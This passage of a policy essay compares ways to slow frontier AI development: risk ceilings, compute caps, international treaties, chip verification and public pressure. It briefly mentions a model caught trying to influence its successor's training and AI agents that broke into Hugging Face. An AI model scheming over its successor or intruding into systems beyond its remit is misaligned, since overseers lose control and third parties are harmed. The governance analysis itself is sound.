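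The AI Futures Project accepts that this risk is enormous. It proposes the ceiling anyway because, in its example, the risk at full speed is 75%, or about 2.5% a month for each company. It also thinks the United States could slow down for only about a year before China caught up, so it set the ceiling at a level one country might achieve alone. The government could lower the ceiling if China adopted similar rules. Even 1% might be hard to reach while AI is changing so fast.

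The calculation assumes development takes 18 months, as it would at full speed, but companies held to a ceiling would probably take longer. If they took 30 months and each used its full allowance, the cumulative risk would be about 60%. Keeping it to 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% a month. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, because the longer exposure to danger could cancel the benefit of going slower.

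In principle, a risk ceiling would slow AI development most when the danger was greatest, and it would reward companies for reducing risk. A company could lower its estimated risk by using a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that it had caught trying to influence its successor's training. It could also move faster when it had strong evidence of safety.

Nobody knows how to estimate these risks well, and assessors would learn very little from experience. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 1% a month, a company would have an 89% chance of getting through a year without one. If it were 3%, the chance would still be 69%. Because a year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for either figure, an assessor could remain badly wrong, and companies would have a strong incentive to prefer the most optimistic assessor.

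By November, the AI Futures Project was arguing against relying on this approach for now. Westover compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. Developers don't yet know how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve one on weak arguments. A rule that only blocks dangerous uses of a model also doesn't protect against theft of the methods for building it. Until researchers develop a better science of risk assessment, Westover prefers simpler rules, such as a six-month lag or a limit on research compute.

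### Choosing between the rules

The rules that are easiest to check mostly fit the danger worst. These ratings are rough judgments and assume that auditors have good access:

| Rule | Ease of checking | Fit to actual risk | Exposure to political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index limit | Moderate, if auditors can test unreleased models | Moderate | Moderate, through the choice of tests |
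| Training compute cap | Easy while frontier models need huge clusters | Poor, and worse as algorithms improve | Low |
| Limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence combined | Hard | Fairly good | High, since officials judge each system |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Moderate | Moderate, but the delay is short | Moderate, since an agency can lengthen the wait |
| Nine-month lag | Moderate | Fairly good in a fast takeoff | Low |
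| Temporary pause | Easy | Poor, since it stops safe work too | Low if it covers every company |
| Compute shares | Fairly easy with publication | Poor, since the share ignores how dangerous a model is | Low |
| Risk ceiling | Very hard | Best, if the assessors are right | High |

The AI Futures Project gives a good reason for the low ratings in the last column. A compute share applies equally to every frontier company, so an official can't easily use it to punish one of them. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could check its records against the set share. Under a risk ceiling, they would have to prove that an assessor's judgment was biased, which would be much harder.

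A government can use more than one rule at once. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps on research compute to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and thought combining them would be best if politics allowed. A compute cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later.

Governments may also want to promise the public a limit on risk and industry a limit on delay, but Gan shows that they may be unable to keep both promises. A risk ceiling fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while fixed compute shares do the opposite. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's guesses, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a ceiling of roughly 1% a month allows if safety research made no progress. Safety research would therefore have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would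 take about 17 months with all of a company's compute devoted to it. If the government allows a year's delay on top of 18 months of normal development, the company has 30 months for all its work.

That looks feasible only because Gan assumes that safety research is fairly productive. If it were less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule could satisfy both limits. Nobody has measured its productivity, so a government that set both limits in advance might later have to break one.

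## Restraint between countries

A government can limit the pace of AI development only at companies within its reach. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A longer pause would require almost every country able to build frontier AI to take part, and no higher authority can force them to.

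### Agreements without an enforcer

States join treaties by choice and can usually leave them, whereas a company can't opt out of its own country's laws. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons program. Other states have to do the enforcing, and they bear part of the cost of any sanctions and risk a war if they go further. Carlsmith adds that a new leader may pull a country out of a deal the previous leader made.

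An agreement between countries therefore has to depend mostly on each side's interest in keeping it. That can be enough in a stag hunt, as long as each side can tell what the other is doing.

Carlsmith places the options on a spectrum, from a treaty that every country joins freely to restraint that one country imposes on all the others. A lot depends on whether the United States and China both sign up willingly. In practice the categories blur, since a country may join "voluntarily" because it would otherwise lose access to chips. Four proposals cover most of the range:

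| Proposal | Who has to agree | What holds it together |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Mutual inspection, and the ability to destroy each other's chips |
| Coalition of democracies | The United States and its allies | The coalition's lead, which it uses to reward or pressure everyone else |
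| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Nobody | The threat of sabotage |

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' fifteen-article treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times the treaty's limit to train its V3 model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

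Within 120 days, countries would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at full capacity, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24. Monitors would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

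The treaty would also restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train, on better AI chips, and on ways of training one model across many scattered sites. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. If efficiency tripled every year, as they assume, then three years from now less than one H100 could do the work of 16 today, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers.

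A council with two initial members, the United States and China, would run the agreement, and each would have a veto. A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, and could call for sanctions. If these measures failed, countries could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. They could also take these actions against countries that never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

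Parts of the draft look weak. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates for the veto by protecting each side's satellites and other intelligence gathering from interference. Signatories would also promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after someone bombed its data centers.

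Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't exist. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, although their proposed limit is 16. They also warn that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a rival's covert project and leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

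They also warned that delay would make the treaty harder to enforce, and it already has. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. By October 2026, METR attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance. A treaty signed now would also have to control what people do with existing models, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

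The main objection is that neither government is close to wanting such a treaty. Carlsmith suspects that a regime is also less likely to win support if it has no serious plan for approving further development. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, such as alignment researchers having a years-long record of solving the field's problems, but they think the halt might last for decades.

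### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal that allows more development. In this scenario, which the group calls Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies make all AI research public, and dozens of them catch up with the frontier. The two countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed.

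Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would first establish control over almost all of their chips. Each would then move its chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", that the other's auditors can check. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet but would take only one or two years to prepare. Auditors in the chip factories would ensure that new chips also go to whitesites. The United States would eventually be able to account for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

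The remaining 1.5% could still matter. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, 1.5% is 42,000. On the assumptions behind MIRI's limit of 16 chips, a single cluster of 42,000 would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in four weeks. It would draw roughly 60 megawatts, so an intelligence agency would probably find it. China could hide the chips better by dividing them among hundreds of small sites, but training one model across so many sites is slow, and Scher and colleagues want to keep it slow by banning research on how to do it better.

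The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of winning below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A commenter on its blog replied that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the deal would still slow the Americans down. The point is reasonable, but China would slow down too, and the race would resume if the United States caught it cheating.

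The most damaging objection is political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement is little more than a transparency channel. Once everyone can see a risky training method, countries decide by majority, weighted by bargaining power, whether to ban it, so the outcome still depends on who is stronger.

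Others objected to the surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules exist so that both countries know where the chips are. That answer works well for chips but would not cover the monitoring of researchers that MIRI's treaty requires.

### A coalition of democracies

In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, limit its rivals' access to chips and build up a lead in AI. The coalition would use that lead to offer benefits to countries that cooperated and put pressure on those that didn't. Carlsmith places this closer to imposed restraint than MIRI's treaty, which assumes that China joins willingly.

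Amodei's current position is more open to coordination with China. In November 2026, he restated the third step of his plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Keeping the controls protects the American lead if talks fail and gives the United States something to offer later. But China may trust the offer less as a result.

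The main objection to a coalition is that it would have to race to get the commanding lead it needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines an American national project to dominate AI, a scenario based partly on Amodei's writing. The project would have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep its own AI under control, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If it had an 80% chance of doing each, independently of the others, it would have about a one-in-three chance of doing all five. The 80% is only an illustration, but Barnett and Scher do rate the risks of war, loss of control and bad values becoming permanent as high. They work at MIRI and prefer a halt, so someone more hopeful about alignment might rate the risks lower. Even a successful coalition would concentrate a great deal of power in its members.

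### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that needs no agreement between countries. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to an overwhelming AI advantage could hack the project, corrupt its training or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. If every state expects this, none gains much by rushing ahead.

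Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in this kind of deterrence, which could grow out of existing rivalries without anyone designing it. But he thinks it looks "dangerously unstable", because it would stop working once a country learned to defend its projects. Barnett and Scher write that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside projects and damage them. Companies are under pressure to tighten their security against theft, and each improvement could weaken the deterrent.

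It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI improves a little at a time, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A government that attacks too early could start a war over a harmless project, and one that waits too long may no longer be able to stop a dangerous one. Sabotage works best against large, visible data centers, so the threat of it might not deter a small team with a much more efficient algorithm.

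### Reassuring a rival

A government is most likely to attack if it thinks another country's AI threatens its survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reduce that fear. They use "restraint" to mean a decision about how to use powerful AI. The United States would credibly commit not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning it would not threaten their existence even if AI made it strong enough to do so.

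A promise like that is hard to believe because AI might change the country making it. Patell and Guest call one version of this the power shift problem. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad, about a thirtieth of its annual economic output, and agreed to forfeit the money if it broke its promise. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the penalty would shrink to a three-hundredth of annual output. In the other version, which they call the type shift problem, new leaders may take over, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

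One familiar approach, which political scientists call tying hands, is to ensure that breaking a promise would hurt whoever made it, usually by making the promise in public. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. "Foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible, would be stronger, but some of the most effective mechanisms would need technology that doesn't exist yet.

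Reassurance is easier if the adversary is uncertain. To fear trampling, it has to believe that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it that way. If it puts those chances at 50%, 40% and 30%, the overall chance of being trampled is 6%. Reassurance that halved the last figure would lower the overall chance to 3%, which might be low enough to make war look worse than the risk. These numbers are invented, but they show why a promise that nobody fully believes could still help. Patell and Guest don't claim that this is the best way to avoid a war. They also don't discuss a more direct form of reassurance, not building such powerful AI.

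### What each side can check

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both depend on knowing what the other side is doing, and sabotage requires knowing where the targets are. A country can start by monitoring from outside, using satellites to photograph data centers and measure their heat, and intelligence agencies to trace electricity use and chip purchases. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how the difficulty of detection depends on a data center's size. The power figures again assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

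| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 140 kilowatts | It may be quite difficult |

Inspectors need the host country's help to find smaller sites. Its police can demand sales records, and inspectors can compare the number of chips sold with the number they count. Inspectors can also watch the chip factories. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stay outside certain weapons plants for 13 years, weighing large vehicles as they left and x-raying some of them. Chips are harder to recognize than missiles, but only a few factories can make the best ones.

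Inspectors then have to check what the declared chips are doing. Training a model with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slower cables between chips can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Cameras and power meters provide further clues. Inspectors can also ask the operator to declare every job, then rerun some of them to check that the results match. If an operator disguised a secret training run as 300 ordinary jobs and inspectors reran a random 1% of all jobs, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the disguised jobs.

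Security features in the chips, like those in Aguirre's plan, could eventually do some of this. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a hostile government. Until then, they would rely on people at the site, and the chips would have to stay off wherever those people couldn't be confident.

Algorithmic research is the hardest activity to detect because a small team can do some of it in an ordinary office, and its most important product may be a few pages of mathematics. MIRI's treaty would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. This may be more feasible than it sounds, because Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. An intelligence agency would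 also pay attention if many of the best-known people in a field stopped publishing and moved to the same city.

Restraint is also easier to enforce because researchers need chips to run experiments. Carlsmith still doubts that either the United States or China could be confident that the other had no secret, state-backed project running on uncounted chips. The surveillance needed to be sure would itself be frightening. Even so, he thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for a few years.

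### The Soviet biological weapons program

A country can secretly break a ban when others can't inspect for violations, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. It was one of the three countries that took formal custody of the treaty in 1972, along with the United States and Britain. It then greatly expanded its biological weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program.

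The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Britain and the United States learned how large the Soviet weapons program was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

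Secret AI research would have some of the same advantages. Biopreparat's equipment could make vaccines as well as weapons, and a research group working on a banned training method could look like one working on medical AI. The scale of the Soviet program also suggests that a determined state can keep even a very large project secret for more than a decade. But growing anthrax doesn't require anything as scarce as a cluster of advanced chips. Verifying limits on compute would be more like nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count the scarce material.

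Pasechnik's defection supports a less noticed provision of MIRI's treaty that would void secrecy contracts for people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. But the veto over inspections would repeat one of the convention's worst mistakes.

### Who can approve the next step

Checking for banned work is easier than deciding what to allow. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that doesn't build AI. Carlsmith doubts that this would work between rivals. An American developer might have to explain its best training methods to an international body. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the American government would assume those methods had leaked. China would have the same worry about its own developers' methods. Any secret project could then use the leaked methods, so the approval process would shorten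 the time the agreement could hold.

MIRI's treaty mostly avoids this because it allows no runs above its limit. Smaller runs can use only techniques from an approved list, so inspectors should see few secrets. A coalition that imposed its rules on others could judge its own developers' safety cases privately, but its rivals would then have no say over what it built.

Plan A removes the secrets by making research public. The leading country would lose its advantage in algorithms, which Carlsmith expects its security agencies to find very hard to accept. Everyone else could also use the published research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably discover and publish a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted American and Chinese officials to monitor closed laboratories instead. Someone replied that both governments would then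 have the dangerous algorithm, and either could run it without the other knowing.

Carlsmith suggests that AI might help with verification. For example, an AI system that both countries had examined could read a safety case and report only whether it met the standard. But the two sides would have to agree that the system was trustworthy, and nobody has built one that rival governments would accept.

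### Where the United States and China stand

Actual contact between the United States and China falls far short of this. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, as Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes. The larger step came during Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25, 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day, using the term "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence".

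The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a plan and said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). Two days later, EconoTimes reported that the channel was still under development and that the governments intended to exchange best practices for testing models.

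Chinese statements support cooperation but don't present it as a way to slow AI down. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that China and the United States should work together on both "the development and governance" of AI. It has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, partly to agree on what basic terms mean. China's official Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. These objections apply fairly well to the coalition Amodei proposed in 2024, and even more closely to American export controls.

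The US and Chinese governments also disagree about who should be in charge of international AI rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that their policy statements conflict over the role of the United Nations and the values that any rules should reflect. China wants the UN to have the central role, while the Trump administration has rejected centralized international control of AI. A deal between the two governments alone might be easier for Washington to accept, but it would give China less of what it says it wants.

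An incident channel between the US and Chinese governments doesn't directly restrain anyone, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government might have taken it for a deliberate American operation, and a quick call could have explained what had happened. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, and California alleges that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of its incidents. The channel's usefulness therefore also depends on companies reporting incidents promptly to their own governments.

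## Social pressure

Even if no law or agreement restrains an AI company, it depends on other people. It needs engineers willing to work for it, paying customers, lenders and shareholders, sites for its data centers, and politicians who leave it alone. Anyone who can withhold one of these can try to slow the company down by threatening to do so.

| Who applies the pressure | What the developer could lose | How a grievance becomes a decision | What limits it |
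|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Talent | Employees object, refuse work or leave, and managers give way to keep them | Leaving is costly, and others may take their jobs |
| Customers | Revenue | Users cancel, and the company changes course to win them back | The alternative may be another frontier developer |
| Investors | Capital | Funds sell shares or refuse new money | Somebody else buys |
| Neighbors of data centers | Sites and power | Residents persuade a council or utility to refuse a project | The company can build elsewhere |
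| Voters | Political favor | Politicians fear losing seats and pass laws | AI is one issue among many |
| Campaigners | Reputation and legal costs | Bad publicity or a lawsuit makes a policy expensive to keep | A company can ignore publicity that costs it nothing |

### What staff can do

Employees have shown how much power they have, though not on behalf of caution. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and a few resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

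The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 28, 2026, made no threat of this kind. It asked for government help in building tools to pace AI research. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it did not ask any company to slow down. One policy expert who had talked to many of the signers told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

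Support was very uneven. Writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count that divides the signers by each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

| Company | Staff | Signers | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

The last figure is probably too high, because the signers include people from other parts of Google. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than these averages. But even at Anthropic, nine out of ten employees didn't sign, although the chief executive did. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so it looks more like staff and management together asking Washington for help than staff putting pressure on management.

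The letter may have done more for trust between the companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Such reassurance helps a lot in a stag hunt. A developer that had assumed its rivals' researchers were all eager to race now had several hundred signatures as evidence to the contrary. However, SpaceX's AI division was notably absent, and a researcher's signature doesn't commit the person who approves the training runs.

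Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter still downplayed the danger. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signers. Both can be right, because weaker wording attracts more signers, but they then endorse a weaker demand.

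### Testing the "race to the top"

Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on social pressure, because it assumes rivals copy responsible practices to compete for recruits. He adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, which outsiders can't check, but they could test predictions based on his claim.

One expected effect of social pressure is that rivals adopt what Anthropic adopts. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Competition for recruits may have been part of the reason, but the British government had also asked companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and the Seoul commitments included the same request. Rivals later influenced Anthropic. OpenAI and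 Google DeepMind made their commitments depend on what competitors did, and about a year afterwards Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026 was a harder test, because the responsible practice cost money. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Employees at rival companies did feel the admiration Amodei describes, but it didn't stop their employers from pursuing the contract.

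Social pressure probably works best when a practice attracts enough recruits to outweigh what the company sacrifices by adopting it. Publishing a safety framework requires little sacrifice, but giving up a military contract or six months of progress is a large one, and a rival that refuses to do the same also gains whatever the careful company has given up.

If the mechanism works so well that the researchers most worried about AI all choose the same employer, that employer's rivals lose the people who would have objected from the inside. The 9.8% and 1.9% in the table are consistent with this sorting, although Anthropic's staff may also have signed more readily because their bosses had.

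### Customers and investors

The Pentagon dispute also set off the best-known consumer boycott of an AI company. After OpenAI announced its own military contract at the end of February 2026, campaigners urged people to cancel ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the app rose 295% in a day. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, topped Apple's US download chart. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added language on domestic surveillance to the contract.

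Complaints rarely change a decision that quickly, but OpenAI's own staff were also protesting, so the change can't be credited to customers alone. The percentage also makes the number of people who left seem larger than it was. If one user in 1,000 normally deleted the app each day, a 295% rise would mean about three more per 1,000.

The boycott did nothing to slow AI development. It was about military use, and many of the customers who left went to another frontier developer, which could spend their subscription fees on its next model. A boycott meant to slow AI would need customers to give up the best models from every company at once. That would be especially hard for businesses whose competitors use them.

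Research on other industries suggests that lost sales aren't the main way boycotts work. Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when the boycott got a lot of media coverage and their reputation was already slipping. AI companies are exposed to heavy media coverage, but it is less clear whether they care enough about their reputations to give in while demand for their products keeps growing.

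Divestment has a weaker record. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found in 1999 that the campaign to sell shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on those companies' share prices, because other investors bought what the campaigners sold. Divestment should matter more to a developer that needs to raise money, as most AI companies do. But a fund that sells its shares gives up its votes, although at Anthropic and Meta it could not have outvoted the founders anyway. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 hurt the companies far more than any divestment campaign has, but investors who sold for financial reasons will buy again when they expect a good return.

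### The neighbors of data centers

Local opposition has stopped more than any of these. A data center needs land, planning permission and a grid connection, and officials who answer to local residents often control at least one of them. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. They fill a public hearing, and the council rejects the project or the developer withdraws.

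*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reported that 833 local groups in 49 states blocked or delayed those projects in the first quarter of 2026, matching the total for all of 2025. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment came to a halt.

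These numbers don't form a trend. "Blocked or delayed" combines cancelled projects with ones that may open a few months late, while the third-quarter figure covers halted investment. A fall from $130 billion to $68 billion might mean that opposition weakened, or that developers stopped proposing sites where they expected to lose. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have also begun to fight back and have won some cases.

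The sums are still large compared with the more than $700 billion that five big technology companies were expected to invest in 2026, although a project's announced value covers several years of spending. The effect on AI depends on how much capacity never gets built anywhere. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If opposition permanently removed a tenth of it, the total would reach any given level about one month late. Removing a third would delay it by about four months, which is comparable to the effect of a fairly ambitious speed limit. This assumes that nobody builds the lost third in another state or country, which would be the obvious response.

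A company short of chips also decides for itself what to cut. It might protect its research by serving fewer customers, the opposite of what the AI Futures Project's compute shares would require. The residents who blocked the site would have no say in that choice, and most of them were never trying to influence it.

### What voters think, and how much they care

Most American adults think AI is moving too fast, and they may want it to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 2026, 64% said AI in the United States was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". The "too fast" share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of 2.9 points.

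*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This is awkward for politicians whose main argument against a slowdown is competition with China, since the public considers it less important than keeping AI under control.

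Other questions produce similar majorities. A poll that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. However, a condition like "proven safe" is easy to agree with, and the institute was campaigning for a ban at the time. The 59% in TechRadar's headline oppose AI data centers in their own community. People often oppose large buildings nearby, so this figure is weak evidence of their views on AI.

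None of these polls shows that people would change their vote over AI. People tend to say yes when asked whether something is important, and the AP-NORC respondents said yes to most things, including protecting workers, growing the economy and minimizing environmental harm. An open-ended question is a better test. Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Through 2025, hardly anyone answered AI. That may have changed since the attack on Hugging Face, and data centers featured in several major races in the 2026 midterms, but a race in which candidates argue over electricity bills doesn't show how people would vote on superintelligence.

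Voters who do care about AI also have trouble finding a party they trust on it. Asked which party they trusted more on AI, 23% in the AP-NORC poll chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Politicians have less to fear from angry voters who see no better option. The Democrats then won back control of Congress, and the frontier AI bills followed within weeks, but the polling does not show that AI decided the election.

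### Statements, hunger strikes and a lawsuit

Campaigners control little that AI developers need, so they try to persuade people who control more. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 800 well-known people had signed at the launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaters urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the later total above 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right, but no government adopted the prohibition.

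Later campaigns sought wider support. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Its text, which appears in *Say No To Reckless AI* on the petition site Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence but also covers jobs, childhood, faith and civil liberties. Such a broad coalition can reach many politicians, but it could split if a company offered actors and teachers good terms and kept developing superintelligence.

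Team Human's *#TeamHuman* pledge asks only for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its organizers are online video makers who say they have more than 300 million subscribers between them, though many people will follow more than one of the channels, and subscribers don't necessarily support the pledge. The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

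A few protesters have gone on hunger strike. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that lasted about a month, and demanded that the company stop racing. Michaël Trazzi held a shorter one outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Neither company met the protesters' demands.

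Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued on November 12, 2026, to try to force restraint on AI companies after persuasion had failed. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the suit asks a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The allegedly unlawful practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

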